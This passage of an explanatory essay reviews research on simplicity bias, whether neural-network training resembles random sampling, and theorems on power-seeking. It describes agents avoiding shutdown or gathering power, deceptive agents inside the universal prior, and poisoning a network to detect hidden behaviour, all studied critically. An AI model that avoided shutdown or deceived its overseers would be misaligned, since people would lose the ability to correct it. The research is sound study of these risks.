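Still, the result shows that a simple solution may be hard to find. Langdon's evolutionary search found working multiplexers because circuits with more correct entries scored higher. A needle function gives no partial credit, even if its description is short. Anyone who argues that a search will find good software or good goals because they are simple must also explain what would guide the search to them.

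### A bound for ordinary maps

Most systems that turn inputs into outputs are much less powerful than a general-purpose computer. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, propose a version of the coding theorem for them. If one draws inputs uniformly, the probability of output x is approximately bounded by

P(x) ≤ 2^(-aK̃(x) - b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of K(x), usually from a compression method. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. One can estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs by the highest estimated complexity, and take b to be 0 by default. For a map with 2^20 outputs and a highest complexity of 40 bits, a is 0.5. An output with an estimated complexity of 10 bits then has a probability of at most 2^-5, or 1 in 32.

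The derivation requires several conditions:

- The map itself has a short description compared with those of its typical outputs.
- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- There are many outputs.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The outputs don't include many strings that look random to a compressor but have a short description.

Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on several systems. One was the folding of RNA, a molecule whose sequence of four chemical letters determines which parts bond together. For sequences of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the possible structures accounted for half of all sequences, and the common structures were simple. Models of a biological clock, plant growth and financial trading also followed the bound. A map based on a random matrix (a large table of random entries) was just as uneven as the RNA map but didn't favour simple outputs. The random entries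 meant that the map had no short description. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) still calls it an open question which systems favour simple outputs. Researchers have also found this bias in neural networks, including the small one that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled.

Unlike Levin's theorem, this bound has no matching lower limit, so an output can be simple and still rare. On a general-purpose machine, any short description of x can serve as a program for x, but an RNA molecule bonds only in the ways that chemistry permits, so it can't implement arbitrary descriptions.

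*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) compares two RNA structures of 15 letters with the same estimated complexity. One is about 560 times as probable as the other, because the rarer structure needs several isolated bonds, which are hard for RNA to form. Similarly, among the toy language's three-instruction programs, 33 always output 0 but only one returns its input unchanged, although both behaviours are very simple.

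A random draw seldom produces an output that is simple but rare, even though there may be many such outputs. According to Dingle and colleagues, outputs whose probability is at least d bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1-d), up to a constant factor. For d = 10, that is about 1 in 500. So the bound predicts fairly well what a random draw will produce, though it is a poor guide to whether a particular simple output is likely. Anyone who argues that a network will probably acquire some goal because the goal is simple needs to show that the network's architecture makes that goal easy to represent.

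Even a rough simplicity measure can help when evidence is scarce. In *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022) trained a program to sort RNA sequences into coarse shapes. They estimated the probability of each shape from its complexity alone and used the estimates as the program's starting point. For 17 shapes of 100-letter molecules, the estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the true probabilities. Using them substantially improved accuracy when there were very few training examples, but made no significant difference when there were many.

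### Agents inside the universal prior

Solomonoff proposed using the universal distribution to predict data. The method starts with all programs, giving shorter ones more weight, discards those that disagree with the data so far, and predicts by the weight of the rest. If some program of K bits generates the data exactly, the method gives the correct next bit a probability below one half at most K + c times, for some constant c, because each such mistake eliminates more than half of the remaining weight. But this guarantee doesn't limit how much harm any one mistake does.

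The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that some of these mistakes might be deliberate. Many short programs simulate universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent agents. These agents could work out that someone elsewhere is making important decisions with the universal prior, the method's initial weighting of programs. They could then arrange for their universe to output the data that person is trying to predict. After a long run of correct predictions, they could insert a false one to influence a decision.

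Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that such programs might be quite common because a lawful universe takes very few bits to specify. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few rules and can produce very complicated patterns.

Suppose someone wants to predict the recordings of a particular camera. An honest program might need 200 bits for the laws of physics and 300 to locate the camera, or 500 in all. A program with scheming agents might need 200 bits for its own laws and 50 to specify where in its universe to read the output. If the agents devote one part in 2^200 of their efforts to this camera, that adds another 200 bits, for a total of 450. The scheming program then has 2^50 times the weight of the honest one. Both have predicted every recording correctly, so by the odds formula the data leave that ratio unchanged.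 But if the agents devote only one part in 2^300 of their efforts to this camera, the scheming program's total rises to 550 bits, and the honest program has 2^50 times as much weight.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Christiano expects the agents to have an advantage because they can look for the most important decisions and choose the most convenient way to output their predictions, while an honest program has to specify the camera's location. One objection is that if many people need to predict some data, there is probably a simple reason why the data matter, and a program could use that reason to find the data directly, without simulating agents who decide whether to deceive anyone. The answer also depends on the machine, since changing the language could outweigh a 50-bit difference.

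*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* also objects that nobody can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program can't run it or simulate anyone else who does. A commenter on that post replied that the agents only need to understand the prior well enough to influence it. The agents would need a more efficient way to predict the data than the method they want to manipulate. That seems possible, since one algorithm often solves a problem much more efficiently than another, but it is a further assumption. It matters most for practical predictors with a limit on running time, because a program that simulated an entire universe would have to finish within that limit.

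Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that he regarded the universal distribution as correct reasoning, so if it gave substantial weight to our being in a simulation whose makers will interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, and there was no attack. He has since changed his mind somewhat. This defence is weak if the weight comes from an arbitrary choice of machine, because we would then have no reason to give the possibility the same weight.

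A commenter on Wyeth's post thinks the difficulty is more about decisions than beliefs. Someone who suspected that simulators were trying to influence a choice could refuse to do what they wanted. That would help a person who examined the predictions before acting on them, but if software acted on the predictions automatically, its designers would need to have anticipated the problem.

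## Does training a neural network resemble random sampling?

Some researchers think that ordinary training of a neural network gives roughly the same result as drawing random weights until some fit the data, a search that would take far too long in practice. If so, a trained network would be like a random draw from all the networks that fit its training data. The odds formula would then apply to it, with random weights as the starting measure and the training examples as the test.

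Scherlis and Belrose split the question into two factors. Let A and B be two kinds of network that do equally well on the training data, such as those that generalise to new data and those that don't. Then

odds that training produces A rather than B = (volume of A ÷ volume of B) × (density of A ÷ density of B).

The volume of a set of weights A is the probability that randomly drawn weights land in A. The density of A is the probability that training ends in A, divided by that volume, so it exceeds 1 if training is more likely than random drawing to produce weights in A. By definition, the probability that training ends in A equals its volume times its density, but people disagree about how much the density matters.

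If training were exactly like random sampling, the density ratio would be 1. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, but find it more plausible that the volume ratio outweighs the density ratio, even at the end of training. This is one form of the volume hypothesis, which claims that trained networks generalise because generalising solutions fill most of the low-error weight space.

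### Guess and check

Researchers call searching for a network by random draws "guess and check". The search draws a set of weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats until a network gets them all right. If a single draw has probability p of computing the right function, it takes 1/p draws on average to find that function. The search may stop sooner, because it accepts any network that fits the training examples.

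To see how much data the method needs, call a function bad if it gets more than a share ε of new inputs wrong. A bad function gets n random training examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n. On average, then, the bad functions that survive the check have a total probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, while the right function always survives and has probability p. The chance that guess and check returns a bad function is therefore at most

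(1 − ε)^n ÷ p.

Suppose p is one in a billion and we want to be 99 per cent sure of an error rate of at most 5 per cent. By the formula, we need about 490 examples. If p is one in 10^18, finding the right function takes a billion times as many draws, but about 900 examples are enough. The number of draws grows with 1/p, while the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) attributes this reasoning to earlier papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues.

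So guess and check is hopeless in practice, but it could learn from a modest amount of data if p isn't too small. Under the uniform measure over functions, which the overfitting parody used, p is so small that the formula requires more examples than there are sums to learn.

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related theorem that replaces p with the probability that a random network fits the training set. One can estimate this probability without knowing the right function. If only one draw in 10^434 fits a set of 10,000 examples, the theorem gives 99 per cent confidence that the networks that fit have an average error rate below 10 per cent. To apply this to trained networks, they had to assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples the zero-error region close to uniformly.

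### Why simple functions take up more room

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for their small network, and the functions that came up most often were all simple, meaning that a compression method could shorten their tables of outputs. The bound by Dingle, Camargo and Louis predicts this. The pattern also appeared in a larger network that labelled 1,000 small photographs.

They also trained the small network on target functions of varying complexity. Its error on new inputs rose with the target's complexity, and it did badly on patternless functions. Such a network generalises only because the problems people give it tend to have some structure.

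Part of the explanation is that, in a large network, far more settings of the weights compute a function that needs only a small network than a function that needs the whole network. Suppose a network with 10 units in each layer can compute the target. A network with 1,000 units per layer can contain a copy of it. Each layer of the larger network receives 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights from the layer before. The 10,000 weights leading into the copy's 10 units must be right, including those that keep the other units from interfering. The remaining 990,000 can take any value because they lead into units that the copy doesn't use.

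Buzaglo and colleagues turned this into a theorem in 2024 for weights that can take only a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend it to continuous weights. A continuous weight has no chance of being exactly right, so they show that a whole neighbourhood of nearly right weights works almost as well. Let the small network have w units per layer and d layers, and the large one W and D. If one draws the large network's weights uniformly from those that fit n examples, its error rate is at most about

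w × d × W × D ÷ n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 units and 3 layers in the small network, and 1,000 units and 10 layers in the large one, the product is 300,000. The large network has nearly 10 million weights, so it can need many fewer examples than it has weights.

The theorem requires that the small network exists, but nobody has to know what it is. Nobody knows how small a network could explain English text, for example. Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels in the training data, though this guarantee is weak for wide networks. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly that share times W. With 1,000 units per layer and 1 per cent of labels wrong, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

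### Does gradient descent find the same functions?

These results are about networks with random weights, and they apply to trained networks only if training behaves similarly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether it does using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a network on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones, stopped as soon as it got them all right, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They did this a million times, starting from different random weights each time.

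There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label 100 images as odd or even, so drawing random networks until one fitted 10,000 images was infeasible. For comparison, the researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to random networks that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide.

The trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong on average, and the approximation to random sampling got 1.61 per cent wrong. The same few tens of labellings had 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a given labelling were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for other training algorithms, and for film reviews and pictures of clothing.

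The agreement is a little less impressive than it seems given the 10^30 possible labellings, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a whole labelling is therefore roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few images will automatically agree about which labellings are likely. The agreement is still good evidence that training and random sampling tend to misclassify the same images.

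Mingard and colleagues suggest that gradient descent resembles random sampling because some functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than others. If the weights that compute one function fill a trillion times as much space as those that compute another, training would need an enormous bias towards the smaller region to reach it as often. They compare this to the evolution of RNA, which tends to produce the structures that are common among random sequences.

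If unequal volumes explain the resemblance, it should weaken when the volumes are less unequal, and it did. When the researchers randomised 20 per cent of the training labels, the trained networks made errors on 13.4 per cent of new images, compared with 5.8 per cent for the approximation to random sampling. The labellings that both methods found accounted for 99.3 per cent of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3 per cent under training, so most training runs ended at solutions that random sampling would hardly ever produce.

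The details of training mattered even with correct labels. With one popular algorithm, the error rose from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent when each step used 512 images instead of 32. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. That is fair when explaining why networks generalise at all, but the differences would matter a lot to anyone who cares about the remaining errors.

### Networks that people trained to generalise badly

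Valle Pérez and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2017) used an extra "attack" set of data to make a standard network generalise badly, and could vary its error on new data from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The worse a solution generalised, the sharper it was, meaning that small changes to the weights did more harm. Wu and colleagues conjectured that bad solutions also occupy much less volume in the space of possible weights, which would explain why ordinary training rarely finds them.

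In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) studied a small network that learned to classify points arranged in spirals. Some weight settings overfit severely, but they filled too little of the weight space to be a likely result of training.

Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis in their 2022 paper *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They compared guess and check with SGD on very simple image tasks. They measured how far each network's outputs were from the right answers using a loss, rescaled so that multiplying all the weights by a constant wouldn't change it. Among networks with a similar loss, the two methods had similar error rates on new images. The researchers concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that any bias of SGD is secondary.

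### Sixteen handwritten digits

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that this similarity came from training the networks badly. They gave a small image classifier 16 examples of handwritten 0s and 7s and used each method to collect 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD scored 83.6 per cent on new images and guess and check scored 82.8 per cent. A standard choice of smaller initial weights raised SGD's score to 96.3 per cent but hardly changed the score for guess and check.

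Large initial weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies an example correctly, it assigns the correct label a probability near 1. The loss is then close to zero and SGD effectively stops early, leaving some examples barely on the right side of the boundary between 0s and 7s. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because doubling every weight in a layer doubles the network's scores for both 0 and 7, so the higher score stays higher.

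Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already got all 16 examples right, but nearly all of them did better on new images after further training. So with this few examples, the best solutions fill only a small part of the space of networks that fit the data, and SGD still finds them. The density ratio in the equation therefore matters a great deal here.

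Part of SGD's advantage over guess and check seems to come from the wider margin its networks leave around the examples. Guess and check accepts networks that are barely right, while SGD goes on to make its answers more confident. But when Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, its networks had losses comparable to those from guess and check, and they still generalised better than random networks with a similar loss.

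They then varied the size of the networks:

- Making networks wider improved the results of SGD but left guess and check about the same. The probability that a random network fits the data didn't change either, so they attribute the improvement to SGD.
- Adding layers made guess and check worse and left SGD the same or worse. They attribute this to the architecture, because it affected both methods.

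Peleg and Hein don't claim that deep networks are worse in general, since deeper networks often do better with plenty of data. Guess and check can't show whether random networks would also improve with that much data, because it would take too many draws. If each label were a coin flip, one draw in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, would fit 32 examples, and every further example would double the expected number of draws. They stopped at 32 examples for the digits and 24 for the photographs.

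### Estimating volumes with more data

Physicists have methods for counting the arrangements of particles at each energy, including arrangements too rare for random draws to find. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these methods to networks with up to a million weights. It treats each weight as a particle that can move along a line, and defines "entropy" as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and a given performance on new data.

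Contrary to Peleg and Hein, they report in the version published in 2026 that typical low-loss networks generally did better on new data than the ones SGD reached. Pakman and colleagues note that these experiments used much more data than Peleg and Hein's, and suspected that this explained the conflict. They therefore estimated volumes for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, with ten classes instead of two.

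To make counting possible, they allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1. Their basic network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many settings have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. It starts with equal estimates for all combinations and then wanders through the settings:

1. Flip a few weights at random and measure the accuracies of the new network.
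2. If the new combination of accuracies has a lower estimate than the current one, move there. If its estimate is k times as high, move there with probability 1/k.
3. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now is by a fixed factor.
4. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, reduce the factor to its square root and reset the record of visits. Stop when the factor is almost 1.

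An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common networks, which do little better than chance. This walk avoids combinations with high estimates, so it also reaches the rare networks that fit the data. The visits even out only when the estimates are in the right proportions. The longest run took 645 hours and consisted of several parallel walks of almost a billion steps each.

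Pakman and colleagues then found the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. The number of such networks falls so quickly on either side of this value that one drawn at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it. The table compares this value with the test accuracy from gradient training for the basic network. Full gradient descent uses all the training images at every step, while SGD uses small batches. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing pictures.

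| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient training had a smaller advantage with 600 examples than with 30 in every comparison, including those for a deeper and a wider network, but the smallest remaining advantage was still 5.4 percentage points. In a few comparisons, the advantage grew between 300 and 600 examples. For the deeper network on MNIST, for example, the advantage of full gradient descent rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

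Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient training dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow. Their conclusion could explain the conflict, but the accuracies only partly support it. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy, whereas the ratio of their errors can still grow. On MNIST, the basic network made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under full gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Whether the two methods are converging therefore depends on the data and on how one measures the difference.

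The experiments differ in the type of weights as well as the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues used binary weights, which need a special form of gradient training, and Yang and colleagues did not. Width may also matter. Yang and colleagues found that typical networks had a larger advantage when the networks were narrow, and Pakman and colleagues report that this advantage vanished in one of the examples once the network was wide enough. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD improves with width, but in Pakman and colleagues' own experiments, random sampling generally improved with width too.

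Gradient training can also do worse than random sampling for a reason unrelated to its final accuracy. In "grokking", a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by the same group as the work on entropy, compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass instead of a crystal. Gradient training can trap the weights in a solution that fits the training data but doesn't generalise, even though typical networks with the same training loss generalise much better.

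### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose take a different approach, which also works for larger networks. They start from a trained network and estimate the volume of the surrounding weights that give almost identical behavior, which they call the network's local volume.

One method is to pick a random direction in weight space and find how far the weights can move before the network's outputs change by more than a small threshold. If the distance is r and the network has N weights, that direction contributes an amount proportional to r^N. Averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the volume of the region where the outputs stay within the threshold.

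Volume is hard to estimate because it depends on distance raised to the power of the number of weights. In a network with a million weights, a direction that extends 1 per cent further contributes about 10^4,321 times as much volume. Nearly all the volume therefore lies in a few unusually long directions, which random sampling almost never finds, so the estimate is usually far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often, using information that common training algorithms already store, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Their method is very unlikely to overestimate by much, and the probability that an estimate is too high by a factor of 10^100 is at most 1 in 10^100.

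They used this method to get the figure of 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) for Pythia 31M, and they say it is unclear how close it is to the truth. The number is less strange than it looks, because it amounts to roughly 12 factors of ten for each of the model's about 31 million weights.

Every trained network has a tiny volume, so a tiny volume doesn't count against the volume hypothesis. The hypothesis can be tested by checking whether networks that generalise badly have even smaller volumes. Scherlis and Belrose did this by "poisoning" an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, rewarding it during training for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still did well on its ordinary training data, but it generalised worse than a normally trained network and had a smaller local volume.

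However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the training. Scherlis and Belrose explain that local volume tends to shrink as a network learns, and that poisoning slowed the poisoned network's learning at first. Its volume fell below the normal network's only around step 30,000, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

This supports one half of the hypothesis, that the volume ratio favours networks that generalise. It doesn't measure the density ratio, so it can't show that training finds these networks because of their volume. The comparison also assumes that the method underestimates both volumes to a similar extent.

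The poisoned network's volume was smaller even when the researchers measured it on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope such measurements could eventually help detect scheming or other hidden behaviour. In this experiment they had a normal network to compare with, but someone examining a single suspicious AI might not.

### Large models, reinforcement learning and goals

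None of these studies tests whether training resembles random sampling in a large model. Pakman and colleagues' largest network has about 152,000 weights. Pythia 31M is much bigger, though still tiny for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around it but not the chance that training would produce it.

The sampling experiments also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which an AI acts and receives rewards. Guess and check needs a fixed list of examples with right answers, but in reinforcement learning the AI's own actions affect which situations it meets next. One could draw random networks and keep those that earn enough reward, but nobody in these studies compared such a sample with networks trained in the usual way.

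The studies also don't compare the volumes of weight space that correspond to different goals. It is easy to check whether two networks label 100 images the same way, but much harder to say which settings of the weights amount to having a goal.

More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter either. The error rates in the guess-and-check formula and in Madhow and Wang's theorem measure errors on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. An AI that would behave badly only in a situation this source never produces has an error rate of zero by these definitions, so guess and check would accept it no matter how many examples it had to pass.

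## Theorems about randomly drawn goals

How an AI behaves in situations unlike its training depends partly on its goals, if it has any, and nobody can reliably read those from a network's weights. Some researchers have therefore asked what a capable agent would do with a randomly drawn goal. They have proved that, under certain assumptions, most goals give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

### A random program is not a random goal

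Most random programs don't pursue a goal. The toy program "double, add 1, double" always ends at 2, but it would be odd to say that it wants to reach 2. It never compares one action with another, and if someone changed the number afterwards, it wouldn't change it back. Programs that crash or loop forever are even less like agents.

Claims about "almost any goal" therefore start with a capable agent and draw only its goal at random. Armstrong's AI with a replaceable utility function is one example. Applying such a claim to real AI requires assuming that people will build agents that pursue goals competently, and that those agents' goals will resemble randomly drawn ones. The first assumption is fairly easy to defend, because developers are trying to build such agents, and most of the dispute is about the second.

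### One final state or two

Alex Turner, who thinks the counting arguments for scheming count the wrong things, earlier worked on the best-known theorems about random goals. The first appeared in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019). A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), gives the simplest illustration, using the video game Pac-Man.

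If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can go on to reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these are the only three final states, and that they are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
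| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six, so if all six are equally likely, it is best two times in three. The numbers don't matter as long as they differ. The result holds for any symmetric draw, meaning one in which shuffling the rewards among the states never changes how likely they are. With 99 final states on the right and one on the left, going right would be best 99 per cent of the time.

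### Shuffling the rewards

Turner and colleagues generalise this to Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more total reward. The total usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ for each step.

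Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right. In the theorem's terms, the right side then contains a copy of the left. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards in the same way makes right better, because the rewards that made left attractive are now available on the right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so among all the shuffled versions of a reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left. This is roughly what the theorem means by "most".

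They also define the power of a state, which measures how well an agent starting there could do on average across many goals:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward starting from the state − reward for the state itself).

The subtraction removes a reward the agent cannot control, and the factor in front converts the total into a kind of average per step. If each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can settle either where it is or in one neighbouring state, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such draws.

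A state can offer more power than another even if most goals don't favour going there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, and a minority of goals that benefit enormously can raise it.

Shutdown is often a single state in these models. For an agent that cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, shutdown is then just one of many places to end up, and under most shuffles of the rewards the agent does better somewhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care enough about the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense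 would disempower anyone else.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The environment is finite, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- One side of the choice contains a copy of the other.
- Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally.

Turner and colleagues mention in a footnote that some shuffles might be more likely than others in practice. In the Pac-Man table, four shuffles favour survival and two favour the ghost. If people are four times as likely to specify each of the two ghost shuffles as each of the other four, the odds of survival change from 2 to 1 in favour to 2 to 1 against, and Pac-Man will probably go left.

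### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and consider any procedure that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some way of shuffling the setting turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. If there are n such shuffles and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many of the shuffled settings lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because one can swap the ghost's reward with the cherry's or with the apple's.

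One procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man left, where he dies, only if the number is 1, so five settings keep him alive and one kills him. A "stubborn" procedure that always sends him left is not retargetable, because changing the setting never changes the direction.

Their results also cover a procedure that ignores its setting and picks one of the three final states at random. Pac-Man then survives two times in three because two of the final states require survival, even though nothing in the procedure resembles a wish to live. The title's claim that these decision-makers "tend to seek power" is therefore weaker than it sounds, since it can be true of something with no goal.

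The paper aims to apply the result to training, where the setting is the reward function that developers pick and the choice is what the trained AI does. It speculates that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because people want to direct them at many tasks. This is plausible, since few people would have a use for a method that produced the same harmless habit regardless of the reward, even though it would be safe.

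However, developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. Most fixed positions of a steering wheel would soon take a car off the road, so we know that letting go of the wheel is dangerous, but we learn little about where drivers go. Similarly, retargetability gives developers a reason to be careful about the goals they train for, but they can't infer from it how often they will get those goals wrong.

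A system's goal can also differ from the reward used to train it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power only "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on.

### Goals that fit the training

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theorems to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns some goal compatible with its training, so the random draw excludes goals that conflict with the training rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about how human override affects an AI's incentives, lists learned goals, under assumptions like these, among the settings where power-seeking has been "proven or measured".

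This is much closer to real training than a draw from all goals, but it still requires a measure over the goals that remain. Suppose training fixes how an agent values ten familiar states. The agent then has to choose among shutdown and two other states, and training covered none of the three. If their values come from a symmetric draw, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 2/3, the same as without any training.

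That draw assumes that nothing the agent learned about the familiar states carries over to the new ones, the assumption Belrose and Pope discredited with their parody about addition. The AI in the coin game learned to go right, so in a new level it would probably walk into a shutdown switch on the right and avoid one on the left. Predicting this requires knowing the rule it learned, and the number of states on each side is irrelevant.

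### Choosing later or leaving it to chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are randomly drawn, and asks what would follow. He randomly assigns each way the world could be a number for how much the agent likes it. Each number is drawn independently, has the same average as the others, and is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it.

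In a single choice between any two options with different expected consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the Pac-Man result, because the two-thirds figure depends on Pac-Man being able to choose between the cherry and the apple after going right. If a coin flip made that choice instead, going right would be worth the average of the two, which would exceed the value of the ghost only half the time.

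With three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. If the values follow a bell curve, the value of a gamble between two equally likely outcomes varies only about 71 per cent as much as the value of a sure outcome, because averaging evens out the extremes. The sure outcome is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The bias can be small, as in Gallow's illustration, where the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

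Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Rhyss, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the first in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such. If an agent is very disruptive, for example, staying alive might leave more to chance than dying would.

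Even the bias towards more choices is uncertain in a particular case. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow explained that an act followed by more choices belongs to more possible plans, so it is more likely to be part of the best one. But such an act may also be less predictable, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

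Gallow's random draw is hard to accept as a picture of real goals, mainly because it assigns each world's value independently. Under his method, knowing that an agent highly values a world with a million paperclips wouldn't help us predict how much it values a world with a million and one. An agent that simply wants more paperclips would value the two worlds similarly, and it would find factories and raw materials useful in most situations. His method could miss this kind of convergence. When people object to his distribution, Gallow asks which one they would use instead, which is a fair question for anyone who relies on "most goals".

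Gallow's other main point, that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, doesn't depend on goals being drawn at random. Being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources first.

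### Power that helps with every goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the idea that most goals favour power. He models an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities over final outcomes are drawn at random. The draw is symmetric and rules out no set of goals in advance except complete indifference. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He defines "wider" in three ways, which lead to different results.

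The simplest case adds options without removing any. Suppose one position lets the agent choose X or Y, and a second lets it choose X, Y or Z. The second position is better if Z is the agent's favourite, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the positions are equally good and the agent picks one at random, so it chooses the second with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

A stronger result holds if one position expands the agent's options in every direction. Suppose that in a weak position the agent can give any one of three outcomes a 40 per cent chance, leaving 30 per cent for each of the others. In a strong position it can give any one of them 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes prefers the strong position. If an agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the weak position is worth 0.55 to it and the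 strong one 0.85. It would accept a risk of up to about 35 per cent of getting the worst outcome for the chance to move from the weak position to the strong one. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may add to an agent's abilities in roughly this way.

One can also compare the options without regard to which outcomes they involve, as Turner and colleagues do when they look for a copy of one position's options among the other's. This gives the weaker result that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more options, but not necessarily more likely. For example, one position might give X for certain, while another offers a choice between Y and a coin flip between X and Y. The second has more options, but the coin flip is never better than both X and Y, so the agent prefers the second position only if Y is better than X, which is true half the time.

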